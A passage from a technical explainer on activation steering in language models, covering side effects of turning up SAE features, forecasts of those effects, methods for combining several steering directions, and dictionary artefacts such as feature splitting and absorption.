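| GSM8K | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Unsurprisingly, turning up a refusal feature makes a model refuse some safe requests as well. The loss of accuracy is harder to explain, because O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the answers to the knowledge, truthfulness and arithmetic questions. The steered model was less accurate in every category of MMLU, including mathematics, and chose option C far more often than any other. By comparison, a written instruction to consider safety raised refusals of unsafe requests to 69.5 per cent and left MMLU accuracy at 68.0 per cent.

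When the researchers turned up a feature with no obvious connection to safety, Phi-3 Mini brought Western philosophy into unrelated answers. In one answer, it claimed that the computer scientist Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Turning up this feature could lower accuracy even more than turning up the refusal feature did, so the lost accuracy probably does not result from refusing more. Turning up a refusal feature in Llama 3.1 8B also lowered accuracy, from 68.0 to 59.1 per cent on MMLU and from 78.9 to 60.7 per cent on GSM8K.

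O'Brien and colleagues wrote that these widespread effects "suggest a lack of modularity" in the features they tested. The philosophy result weakens that reading, because if steering two unrelated features does similar damage, the damage may come more from the steering method than from either feature.

### Three causes of side effects

A side effect can arise in at least three ways, and each calls for a different control.

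| Cause | What happens | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | The feature changes the effect of another feature, on which the other behaviour depends | At normal strengths, repeat the change with the other feature removed, and see whether the side effect changes |
| Push outside the normal range | The altered activation is unlike those that ordinary text produces, and later layers respond abnormally | Reduce the strength to values seen in ordinary text, or push equally hard along a random direction or an unrelated feature |
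| Badly isolated feature | The direction carries several concepts, or a different concept from the one in its label | Test it on text that contains one concept without the other, or use a different direction for the intended concept |

A well-isolated feature can also have a side effect at normal strength without interacting with other features, if later layers use it for two purposes. In that case, removing other features doesn't change the side effect.

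The philosophy feature is a control for the effects of an abnormal push, and it makes such a push the most likely explanation for much of the damage in Phi-3 Mini. Even at a normal value, holding a feature fixed throughout a text is unusual, because most features are active on few tokens. The control is not decisive, though, because both features came from the same fairly small dictionary of 24,576 entries and could both be badly isolated.

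The gender-bias result is more ambiguous. The sweet spot is the range of steering strengths in which test scores hold up, and it may not match the range of values that a feature takes in ordinary text. Anthropic warned that its steering method might produce internal states that are extreme or "ungrammatical" for the model. Steering along a random direction that disturbed the model equally would show how much age-bias scores change under any disturbance of that size.

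### What a feature responds to and what it causes

Researchers usually label a feature by the text that activates it rather than by its effects. An SAE uses one set of weights to read a feature's strength from the activation and another, the feature's direction, to write it back. The contexts in which the feature fires depend on the reading weights, but the effect of steering depends on what later layers do with the direction, which SAE training doesn't take into account.

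Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, measured the effects directly. They steered Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, with one direction and had it write hundreds of short texts. They then fed these texts back through the model and used an SAE to record which features were active. The effect of the direction is

y = average feature strengths in steered texts − average feature strengths in unsteered texts

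One feature in this model fires on months such as "January", but only when they follow a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with it made the model write the digits of years, which often come next in such dates. Similarly, a feature that fires on "say" increased the activity of one that fires on "hello". Neither effect requires an interaction or an abnormal push, since a feature that helps predict the next word will often affect a different topic from its own.

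The month feature had its largest effect on a feature that has no clear meaning and is active on 45 per cent of tokens. This effect was more than three times as large as the next. A list of effects on labelled features can therefore omit the biggest change.

Labels can also be wrong about what activates a feature. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. One feature with the automatic label "references to coffee" fired on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". Turning it down made the model use words such as "casket" instead of "coffin" in a sentence about a funeral. Someone who trusted the label would mistake this for a side effect. The funeral sentence is a good test of whether the feature isolates the concept of coffee, because "coffin" contains the letters without the concept.

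Five features in a single layer had labels about coffee. Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to suit each label, such as "cold brew" for a feature about drinks and "WiFi" for one about cafés. The matching feature had the strongest response for only two of the five sets of terms, so the labels were a poor guide to how the features differed. Such overlap can arise when a dictionary splits one concept into several features. Another feature had a label about climate change but was active on more than 96 per cent of tokens.

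Even a correct description of when a feature fires may not predict the result of steering. A feature labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" fired on "Racing Pigeon". But when asked for an example of a bird, the model named the American robin, not a pigeon, at steering strengths of 2, 5 and 10. Ronge and colleagues looked for revealing cases and did not estimate how common they are, so their examples show that such failures exist and are easy to find, but not that most features behave this way.

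### How hard and where to push

The usable range of strengths can be narrow. Ronge and colleagues turned up a feature about coffee and health and gave the model the prompt "My favorite drink is". The completion was "coffee" at a strength of 5, but at 6 it began with hot tea and mentioned coffee only afterwards. At 8 the grammar began to break down. With a tennis feature, the favourite sport named in the output changed from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1 and to tennis at 2. The researchers used a single random seed, so the change to soccer may be partly because baseball and soccer are both common answers and were almost equally likely.

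Ronge and colleagues also criticise the sweet-spot test because a feature that hardly affects the model would pass it easily. Good MMLU scores don't show that steering has the effect described by the feature's label. This is a fair objection to using MMLU alone, but the changes in bias scores show that several of Anthropic's features did have effects within the range.

Side effects also depend on which tokens the steering affects. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares steering methods on Llama-3.3-70B. One method pushes the activation whenever it falls on the wrong side of a boundary between honest and dishonest text. It caused a large drop on MMLU because many neutral tokens also fell on the wrong side and were corrected unnecessarily. The gentlest method stayed within about 3 points of the unsteered model. As a related remedy,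 O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only when a separate classifier flags the prompt as risky.

Another control is to reverse a weak push. A general disturbance should do similar harm in both directions, while a specific link between two concepts should have opposite effects when the push is reversed. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of steering methods, some weak pushes improved scores on abilities they were not meant to affect. Reversing the push removed or reversed these gains, which points to a specific link. The test does not show whether the link comes from the network's own computation or from a direction that mixes two concepts.

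### Side effects without broken text

The best evidence that side effects are more than general damage comes from Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They studied 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, taking initiative and disclosing uncertainty, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. To get a direction for each behaviour, they subtracted the average activation on prompts that suppress the behaviour from the average on prompts that express it, so the directions were not SAE features.

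They first found the widest range of steering strengths over which the model's text did not degenerate. They then sampled replies at five strengths within that range, and another model scored every reply from 1 to 4 for each of the 67 behaviours. They measured each side effect as the slope of that behaviour's score against steering strength.

Between 33 and 50 per cent of the pairs tested showed a significant side effect. Steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others, and the median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points. A random direction of the same length can be a weak control, because a model may be much less sensitive to it than to the steering direction. But the researchers also excluded steering strengths that damaged the text, so general damage is unlikely to explain most of the effects.

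About 64 per cent of the variation in the side effects lay along a single scale from terse to elaborate replies, compared with 9 to 10 per cent for the strongest pattern in unsteered replies to the same prompts. This may be because many of the directions contain a component for longer or fuller answers, which would mean they were poorly isolated, or because the later layers turn different interventions into the same change of style. Neither explanation would account for all the side effects, since about half of the significant ones hardly changed when the researchers removed the terse-to-elaborate pattern.

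Side effects were also often asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26 per cent had effects with opposite signs. The angle between two directions is the same in either order, so it cannot predict this asymmetry. Measures of similarity explained at most 23 per cent of the variation in side effects, so a direction with little similarity to the refusal direction may still change how often the model refuses.

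Ong and colleagues made better predictions by treating the steered behaviour and the affected one differently. Using ordinary text, they fitted a linear map W from activations at the steered layer to activations a few layers later, and a probe rⱼ that detects behaviour j there. Their forecast for steering along direction vᵢ is

predicted effect on behaviour j = ⟨Wvᵢ, rⱼ⟩

For the strongest tenth of predicted effects, the forecast got the direction of change right in 68 to 78 per cent of cases, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common direction. The affected behaviour's general sensitivity predicted the size of an effect better than the forecast did. Because W is fixed, the forecast also can't account for interactions that vary with the other features in a prompt.

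### Designing a direction with fewer side effects

If researchers can measure the effects of a direction, they can look for one with fewer unwanted effects. Chalnev and colleagues measured the effects of 50,000 directions from a larger dictionary. To make the pushes comparable, they adjusted the strength of each until the model's prediction loss rose by 0.5. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts the change ŷ in every feature from a steering direction x:

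ŷ = xM + b

The column Mⱼ of the matrix M is the direction that raises feature j most for its length. The constant b captures changes that steering tends to cause whatever the direction, and Mb is the direction that would most strengthen those common changes. The method, called SAE-targeted steering, subtracts one from the other:

s = Mⱼ/‖Mⱼ‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

The formula counteracts the common side effects but doesn't cancel unwanted changes in every other feature individually.

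Chalnev and colleagues tested targeted directions by steering Gemma-2-2B towards nine topics or styles. They multiplied two scores between 0 and 1, one for meeting the goal and one for coherence. At the best strength for each task, the targeted directions averaged 0.36, directions taken from contrasting prompts 0.22, and the SAE's own feature directions 0.13. The difference was largest for London, where the feature direction scored 0.006 and the targeted one 0.538. A feature's own direction is thus often a poor way to produce the concept in its label. But the scored texts were only 32 tokens long, so the result is not evidence that knowledge and reasoning survive steering.

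Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods for a wider range of side effects, but did not include SAE-targeted steering. They used two sizes of Gemma-2 and 500 concepts, and combined eleven measures of fluency, ability, safety and reliability into one score for side effects. Any activation-based method that made the models express the concepts more strongly than a written prompt also caused more side effects. One of the strongest methods, which learns a direction and when to apply it, raised concept expression by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2 in the larger model. Its average side effect was 0.12, with each measure scaled to its range.

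Steering methods that learned their directions by training on examples generally caused fewer side effects for a given gain than methods that took them from activation statistics or SAE features. In the smaller model, 11 of the 13 methods compared reduced answers' relevance to the instruction more for prompts in other languages than for prompts in English. Yang and colleagues still consider steering useful when someone needs a stronger effect than a prompt can produce.

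### How far removing a feature shifts the output

Removing a feature changes the probabilities of many possible next tokens, wanted or not. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, predicted the total change with a quadratic formula. If an intervention changes an activation by δ, then

KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. It has its minimum, zero, when they are the same, so it grows with the square of a small change. The matrix G measures how sensitive the output is to each direction, given the current prompt. Removing a feature with strength z and direction d means making the change δ = −zd, so the predicted KL divergence is ½z²dᵀGd. Removing a weak feature can therefore affect the output more than removing a strong one, if the output is more sensitive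 to the weak feature's direction.

The formula is half the variance of the changes in the logits, with each token weighted by its probability. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, both equally likely, and removing a feature raises one logit by 0.4 relative to the other. The variance is 0.04, so the predicted effect is 0.02, which is almost exactly right. If the model already gives one token a probability of 99 per cent, the same change has an effect of only about 0.0008. The effect of removing a feature therefore depends on how certain the model is, even when the logits change by the same amount.

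Picozzi tested the formula on 303 removals of SAE features at layer 12 of Pythia-410M. It ranked the removals by total effect almost exactly right, with a rank correlation of 0.997 between predicted and measured effects, compared with 0.896 for the features' strengths alone. The test covered 57 features from one dictionary in one small model, and a rank correlation doesn't show that the predicted sizes are exact.

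The formula gives a total and doesn't identify which tokens become more or less likely, whether anyone wanted the change, or what the feature means. Attribution patching predicted the size of the effect on particular tokens very well, with a rank correlation of 0.987. To estimate how selective a removal is, Picozzi divided the square of its predicted effect on the chosen tokens by δᵀGδ. This ratio had a rank correlation of 0.935 with the share of the total probability change that fell on those tokens, compared with 0.506 for attribution patching.

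The formula also becomes less accurate as the change grows. In the example with two equally likely tokens, a logit change of 4 instead of 0.4 gives a predicted effect on the output of 2.0, but the true effect is about 1.3. Steering can easily make changes this large. Raising a feature from its highest observed strength to ten times that value changes the activation nine times as much as removing it would, so the formula predicts 81 times the effect, if it still applies at all. It also treats the removal as a single change, so it doesn't separate a feature's own contribution from its interactions with other features. Because it squares the change, the effect of altering several features together generally isn't the sum of their separate effects.

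The same formula can help choose a steering direction. The usual choice is the gradient q, the direction that most increases the desired behaviour for its length. Picozzi instead used (G + αI)⁻¹q, which favours directions that achieve the same gain with less change to the output. The small constant α keeps the calculation stable. In two small instruction-tuned models, both directions reduced flattery by the same average amount, but the corrected direction changed the output on unrelated prompts 8 to 74 times less. Scores on a 20-question multiple-choice test did not differ between the two directions, but each question was worth 5 percentage points, so the test could not measure smaller changes.

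## Adding several directions at once

Turning up even one direction can cause unintended changes in behaviour. People often want several changes at once, such as an answer that is in German and brief. The easiest way to get them is to find a direction for each behaviour separately and add them all to the activations. Whether this works depends partly on the angles between the directions and partly on what the later layers do with them.

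### Perpendicular directions can still interact

Suppose u₁ and u₂ are directions of length 1. Adding s·u₁ to an activation changes its component along u₂ by s·cos θ, where θ is the angle between the directions and cos θ is their cosine similarity. If the directions are perpendicular, cos θ is 0, so adding or removing one doesn't change the component along the other.

This guarantee covers only the layer where the experimenter makes the change. Suppose features A and B lie along perpendicular directions with strengths a and b, and the next layer has two neurons. One adds ReLU(a + b − 2) to a word's score, and the other subtracts ReLU(b − a) from it.

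| a | b | First neuron | Second neuron | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | +2 |

Removing A from the bottom row leaves B at strength 2 but shifts the change in score from +2 to −2. B lowers the score on its own but raises it when A is present, so the interaction is +4. This interaction depends on the weights of the neurons, so the angle between A and B can't predict it. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) finds that perpendicular directions in real models can also affect each other in later layers.

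Another proposed sign of independence is that the order of two interventions doesn't matter. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) applied two directions related to moral judgement at layers 5 and 10 of a model, in both orders. Swapping the order changed the result by 0.72 on average, compared with 0.92 for random pairs of directions. About 8 per cent of the random pairs depended on order even less, so this is modest evidence of independence. Insensitivity to order is also weak evidence of additivity. Adding A and B at the same layer gives the same activation in either order, but they interact strongly in the table.

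### When plain addition works

An early test of plain addition mostly failed. In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) found directions for five behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat: agreeableness, anti-immigration views, myopia (preferring small immediate rewards), sycophancy and wealth seeking. They summed or averaged the five in several ways, added or subtracted the result at layer 15, and counted how often the model chose the answer matching each behaviour on two-option questions. Only myopia changed substantially as intended. Adding the combined direction generally made the model choose anti-immigration answers less often. Some combinations made the model give the same answer to nearly every question.

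Adding each direction at a different layer, from 11 to 15, worked better. Myopia and wealth seeking changed about as much as when steered alone, while the effects on agreeableness and anti-immigration views were smaller and less reliable. Sycophancy hardly changed, but it hadn't changed when steered alone either. Van der Weij and colleagues had expected steering at one layer to disrupt steering at the next, but they saw little sign of this.

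In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) asked whether such failures came from poor choices of layer and strength. They used Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 14 and 32 billion. For each model, they tested each direction alone at four layers and five strengths, then combined the directions at settings that had worked well individually. In the smallest model, they added a direction for the output language at layer 6 and one for conciseness at layer 14.

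The language score was the share of replies that a classifier assigned to the target language with more than 95 per cent confidence. The conciseness score was the proportion by which steering shortened the reply. A second model judged whether the reply was still relevant and coherent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these three scores, which falls steeply if any one is low. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have an ordinary mean of 0.70 but a harmonic mean of 0.54. A reply that is perfect in language and relevance but half the original length scores only 0.75, so the fairest comparison is with a written prompt that asks for the same things.

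Adding the language and conciseness directions together generally scored below the prompt, and the results varied widely between languages. The smallest Llama model did worst, and Qwen2.5-14B did best, with high scores for most languages. Combining the language direction with one that makes the model refuse less worked better, beating the prompt on average in all four models. Adding all three directions also beat the prompt on average in all four models, though the results varied more between languages.

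Kang and colleagues suggest, as a preliminary explanation, that the difference comes from the angle between the directions. Language and refusal directions were almost exactly perpendicular, while language and conciseness directions overlapped slightly in the later layers. But at least part of the difference has a simpler explanation. Asking for a short answer in German is easy, so the prompt was a hard baseline to beat, whereas asking a model not to refuse often fails because its training works against the request. The overlap also appeared in late layers, but the directions were added in early and middle ones.

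Studies of personality give a similarly mixed picture. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added directions for "outgoing" and "compassionate" at a single layer, and both extraversion and agreeableness rose. When they subtracted the compassionate direction, extraversion stayed high and agreeableness fell. This shows that two directions can share a layer, but the unsteered model already scored 91 out of 100 for compassion, which left little room for the addition to raise it. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) studied the same five broad traits and concluded that their directions are slightly coupled, which limits independent control.

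Steering gets harder as more directions are added. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards one, two or three conversational tones and measured a gain that is positive only if every tone improves. With plain addition, the gain was between 2.5 and 3.3 for one tone, between 0.3 and 1.2 for two, and slightly negative in every model for three. Some directions opposed each other ("concise" and "expert" had a cosine of −0.45), and others overlapped ("casual" and "empathetic" had a cosine of 0.46). The directions also differed in length, so the longer ones could dominate the sum.

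Their alternative is to rotate the part of the activation that lies in the space spanned by the trait directions. They turn this part towards a mixture of the wanted traits without changing its length, and leave the rest of the activation alone. They rotate only tokens whose activations point away from a wanted trait, and can add a small extra push afterwards. This reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The gain for three tones stayed positive in all three models, but only between 0.02 and 0.59.

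### Directions that overlap

Adding directions that overlap strongly can produce too large a push. Two pushes of length 1 with a cosine of 0.87 between them combine into a push of length 1.93. If the model's response levels off beyond length 1, the second push has almost no additional effect, even if the two behaviours depend on separate computations in later layers.

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, tested two remedies, mostly on Llama 2 7B Chat. First, they set an activation's position along a direction instead of pushing it by a fixed amount. To reach a target position t along a direction u of length 1, they use

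x′ = x + (t − ⟨u, x⟩)u

Setting an activation's reading along a direction to a target value doesn't move the activation if it is already there. But when two directions overlap, setting the second reading can undo the first. Suppose the directions have a cosine of 0.87, an activation starts at zero, and the experimenter sets the first reading to +1. The second reading is then 0.87. Setting it to −1 takes a step of −1.87 along the second direction, which lowers the first reading to about −0.63.

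The second remedy is to change coordinates. The researchers write the relevant part of the activation as an amount of the first direction plus an amount of the second, set both amounts, and convert back. The directions are perpendicular in these coordinates, so the order in which the amounts are set no longer matters.

They tested the remedies on pairs of traits, such as seeking power and coordinating with other AI systems. They scored each trait by the average logit gap between the answer that matched it and the one that didn't. Sensitivity is the standard deviation of one trait's score when they changed the strength of the other trait. Range is how far they could move the first trait's score while holding the other trait fixed at a low or high setting. The table averages results over five pairs with cosines between 0.62 and 0.87, measuring each trait in turn.

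| | Sensitivity | Range, other trait low | Range, other trait high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pushes | 1.51 | 1.55 | 1.79 |
| Set one after the other | 0.98 if set first, 0.36 if set second | 3.22 | 3.04 |
| Set in perpendicular coordinates | 0.83 | 3.22 | 3.51 |

Most of the improvement comes from setting positions instead of pushing. The change of coordinates removes the dependence on order, but it doesn't lower the average sensitivity. When the researchers set one trait after the other, the sensitivities were 0.98 and 0.36. Their average is 0.67, which is lower than 0.83.

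The ranges give better evidence of interaction than sensitivity, which doesn't distinguish an interaction from a constant off-target effect. With fixed pushes, the coordination score had a range of 0.60 when power was low and 1.80 when it was high, so the power direction tripled how far the coordination direction could move the score. In perpendicular coordinates, the ranges were 1.97 and 2.57.

Wealth seeking and myopia serve as a control because their directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.03. With fixed pushes, the wealth score still had a sensitivity of 0.57 to myopia. Setting the positions reduced the sensitivity to about 0.22, with or without the change of coordinates. Much of the interference between these two traits therefore can't come from overlap at the steered layer.

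In another test, Ogasawara and colleagues tried to make the model less sycophantic but warmer. The figures are percentages.

| | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy only | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| More warmth only | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, fixed pushes | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, set in perpendicular coordinates | 51.5 | 43.0 |

The effects of the fixed pushes on warmth almost add up, although the researchers describe the result in the fourth row as interference. The sycophancy push alone lowers warmth by 35 points and the warmth push alone raises it by 4.5, which predicts a warmth score of 31 with both, close to the actual 30. The four-run formula gives an interaction of only −1 point for warmth and +6 for sycophancy. Warmth falls mainly because steering against sycophancy also reduces warmth by a large amount, and the warmth direction is too weak to make up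 for it. Even the best method left the model less warm than it was without steering.

Changing the coordinates also raised warmth from 30 to 42 when the pushes were fixed. This is puzzling because a push along a new coordinate moves the activation along the same original direction as before, so by the method's formulas, a push of the same size should have the same effect in both systems. The gain probably comes from a different choice of strengths or an implementation detail.

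Another approach is to find a direction for the combination itself. In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three models answer questions as fictional characters. They found a joint direction for a pair of traits, such as logical analysis and exploring possibilities, by comparing the ten characters who scored highest on the two traits combined with the ten who scored lowest. They then approximated this direction with a weighted sum of the two single-trait directions. If the joint direction has length 1, the part that the sum failed to capture had an average length of 0.38 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.35 in Qwen3-8B and 0.19 in Gemma-3-4B. That part was about twice as long when they used the directions of two unrelated traits instead.

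The single directions therefore capture most of the joint direction, since the leftover of 0.38 accounts for about 14 per cent of its squared length. Some of that leftover may be noise from using only 20 characters per direction. Zai and colleagues didn't test whether steering with the weighted sum changes behaviour in the same way as steering with the joint direction.

### Learning how to combine directions

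If the right strength for one direction depends on the others, a model can learn it. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, kept the directions fixed and trained a gate for each one at every layer. A gate computes the strength from the current activation h:

strength = w · h + b

They trained the gates on example replies, first separately and then with both directions active. They tested nine models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on the 126 pairings of nine languages with 14 behavioural targets. The scores are again harmonic means of success on each target and, usually, relevance.

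| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Constant addition at every layer | 49.6 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Written prompt | 72.4 |
| Second gate trained with the first one fixed | 78.3 |
| Gates trained together | 82.5 |

The directions were nearly perpendicular, so overlap is unlikely to explain the 18-point gap between gates trained separately and gates trained together. A gate trained alone never receives activations that another direction has already changed. But joint training also used example replies that showed both attributes, so the gap is not due to interaction alone. Training each gate alone on the same replies would help separate the effect of interaction from the effect of the training data.

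The gates overlapped more after joint training. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average product of their strengths rose from 0.08 to 0.46, while the share of cases in which they had the same sign fell from 71 to 39 per cent. The best way to use a "German" direction evidently depends on what else the experimenter is steering.

Joint gates also did less damage to general knowledge. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, two Llama models averaged 70.7 per cent without steering, 63.9 with two jointly gated directions and 41.6 with two constant ones. The rotation from *ORBIT* scored 48.2 in the comparison on the 126 pairs, slightly below constant addition, although it beat plain addition in most of Ghasemi and colleagues' own tests. Rankings of these methods don't carry over well from one benchmark to another.

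*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) uses a related method that learns the directions one after another, each from activations that the earlier ones have shifted. Without this step, the model met several personality targets at once much less often.

In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) steered models through the input instead of the activations. They trained an artificial token for each of 15 requirements, such as answering in Spanish or using 10 to 50 words. They then froze these tokens and trained one more, which goes between two requirement tokens and works like "and". On Qwen3-8B, when a pair included a requirement that was not used to train the "and" token, replies met both requirements 76.9 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for written instructions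 and 62.1 per cent for the requirement tokens without "and". With three requirements, replies using the "and" token met all of them 59.5 per cent of the time, but accuracy could still change by about 25 points depending on the order of the tokens.

These methods give up the main attraction of plain addition, which is being able to find a direction once and combine it freely with others. Gurgurov and colleagues train a new set of gates for each combination, and 20 attributes make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. The "and" token avoids this, but each new requirement still needs its own training. The success of these methods is also weak evidence that directions are modules, since the gates adjust each direction to the others it is combined with.

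### How far the studies disagree

Plain addition looks reliable in some of these studies and hopeless in others, but they tested quite different things.

| Study | Directions combined | Where they enter | Result of plain addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Weij and colleagues | 5 | All at one layer | Clear intended effect for one behaviour |
| Van der Weij and colleagues | 5 | One layer each | Two behaviours change about as much as alone |
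| Kang and colleagues | 2 or 3 | Each at a layer that worked well alone | Beats a prompt in some combinations |
| Feng and colleagues | 2 | Both at one layer | Both traits move as intended |
| Gurgurov and colleagues | 2 | Both at every layer | 23 points below a prompt |

Gurgurov and colleagues added both directions at the same strength at every layer, which meant 64 additions in a model with 32 layers. Kang and colleagues, whose group overlaps with Gurgurov's, made two. The poor result in one study is compatible with the better results in the other.

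The strength of the pushes alone can decide the outcome. When Ogasawara and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B for truthfulness, toxicity and bias, fixed pushes at the usual strength reduced the share of desired answers on a truthfulness test from 63.0 to 43.5 per cent. Limiting the pushes to the range where each direction worked raised the share to 54.0 per cent, and setting positions raised it to 84.0. Setting positions with the change of coordinates gave 78.5, slightly worse than without it.

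Definitions of success differ just as much. Feng and colleagues asked whether both traits moved in the intended direction. Radevski and colleagues required each reply to meet every requirement exactly, and with plain addition only 1.6 per cent of replies with two requirements did so. Even those replies scored 1.1 for quality on a scale from 1 to 5, which suggests broken text more than a conflict between two behaviours. A strict standard also becomes harder to meet as requirements are added, even if they don't interact. If a model meets each of three requirements 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it meets all three only 51 per cent of the time.

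The studies therefore find fairly consistently that two directions with little overlap can often work together if each has a suitable layer and strength, and that results get worse with more directions, more overlap or stronger pushes. They provide much less evidence about additivity, because most checked only whether both behaviours appeared, not whether the joint effect equalled the sum of the separate ones. The MMLU-Pro experiment did fit a sum of separate effects to its results, but that sum explained only about a third of the variation in accuracy.

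### Adding changes to the weights

Fine-tuning raises the same question for a model's weights. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, subtracted a model's original weights from its fine-tuned ones and treated the difference as a direction for the task. Adding several such differences to the original model can give it several skills, and subtracting one can weaken a skill. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) argue in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* that this works when each difference changes the model's output only on inputs from its own task. This condition is a form of confinement that concerns the effects of the changes rather than the angle between them. Recent results suggest that it often fails. Radevski and colleagues trained a small set of weight changes for each requirement and merged them with a method designed to reduce interference.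 The merged model met both requirements in 81.5 per cent of replies for the pairs used to train the "and" token, but in 44.8 per cent for held-out pairs and 17.6 per cent for held-out sets of three. The held-out pairs are partly harder in themselves, since accuracy with written instructions also fell, from 90.7 to 71.8 per cent, though that is about half as many points as the merged model lost. One such pair, German with every word capitalised, conflicts with the normal rule that only nouns and the first word take a capital.

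## Whether the interaction lies in the network or in the dictionary

Most of the experiments so far divide a model's activity into features and then test how the features combine. If the division is wrong, features can look entangled even when the network handles the underlying quantities separately.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, a and b, and the later layers compute ReLU(a − 1) + ReLU(b − 1). The effects of a and b always add up. Suppose also that a dictionary has learned two features that mix them. P adds 1 to both numbers, and Q adds 1 to a and subtracts 1 from b.

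| Features present | a | b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Q only | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 0 | 1 |

P and Q have an interaction of +1, the same as a pure AND, although a and b do not interact. This interaction depends on both the dictionary and the thresholds in the later layers. The practical question is how much of the measured interaction a better dictionary would remove.

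### Splitting and absorption

First letters are a convenient test for an SAE dictionary because it is easy to check which letter a word begins with. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) had Gemma-2-2B name the first letter of a word and looked for the SAE features that carried this information. They trained a linear probe for each letter to guide the search.

One SAE had two features for the letter L, one that fired on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another that fired on tokens starting with a capital. This is called splitting, and it often happens when a dictionary grows. Someone who took the lowercase feature to mean "starts with L" would find that removing it matters for some L words and not others, even if the two features together behave consistently. Chanin and colleagues don't consider splitting a serious problem, because both features are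 easy to recognise.

Absorption is harder to notice. Another SAE had a feature that fired on most tokens starting with S but not on "short", a word the model can spell. A feature for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction overlapped only slightly with the probe's direction for S (a cosine of 0.12, about a fifth of the S feature's), but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of that direction to the residual stream. Ablating it affected the model's ability to name the letter far more than ablating any other feature. When Chanin and colleagues first removed the probe's direction from the feature, ablating what remained had no significant effect.

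The sparsity penalty explains why SAEs learn such features. Suppose "short" and "starts with S" have perpendicular directions of length 1. Using both features at strength 1 gives a penalty of 2. A single entry that points halfway between the two directions can rebuild the same activation at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. The SAE therefore does better if its "short" entry includes the S direction and its "starts with S" entry stays off for that word. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy model with four known features. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE's entry for the more general feature stopped firing when both were present.

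Absorption causes two apparent failures of modularity in the network. At least in the toy model, both come from the dictionary and would disappear if it had an entry for each true feature. Ablating "short" also damages spelling, which looks like an off-target effect. Ablating "starts with S" affects most S words but not "short", which looks like a failure of constancy.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, so training a larger dictionary doesn't solve the problem. Their measure probably underestimates it, since they counted a case only if the main features were completely off and one other feature clearly dominated.

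### Entries for combinations

A dictionary can also have entries for combinations of concepts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) explain this with coloured shapes in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. A small dictionary might have three entries for colours and three for shapes, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine entries, one per combination, and represent each coloured shape with only one. The sparsity penalty favours the second solution.

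Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested this on data whose true features they knew. Each input combined one of two features from one set with one of two from another. The SAEs tended to learn entries for the four combinations rather than the four features, and changing the learning rate or the strength of the penalty did not reliably prevent this. Even when 75 per cent of the inputs contained only one feature, the SAEs did not always find the true features. But this setup unusually favours combinations, because two sets of two give exactly as many combinations as features. With larger sets, each combination becomes rare, and Anders and colleagues expected SAEs to recover the true features.

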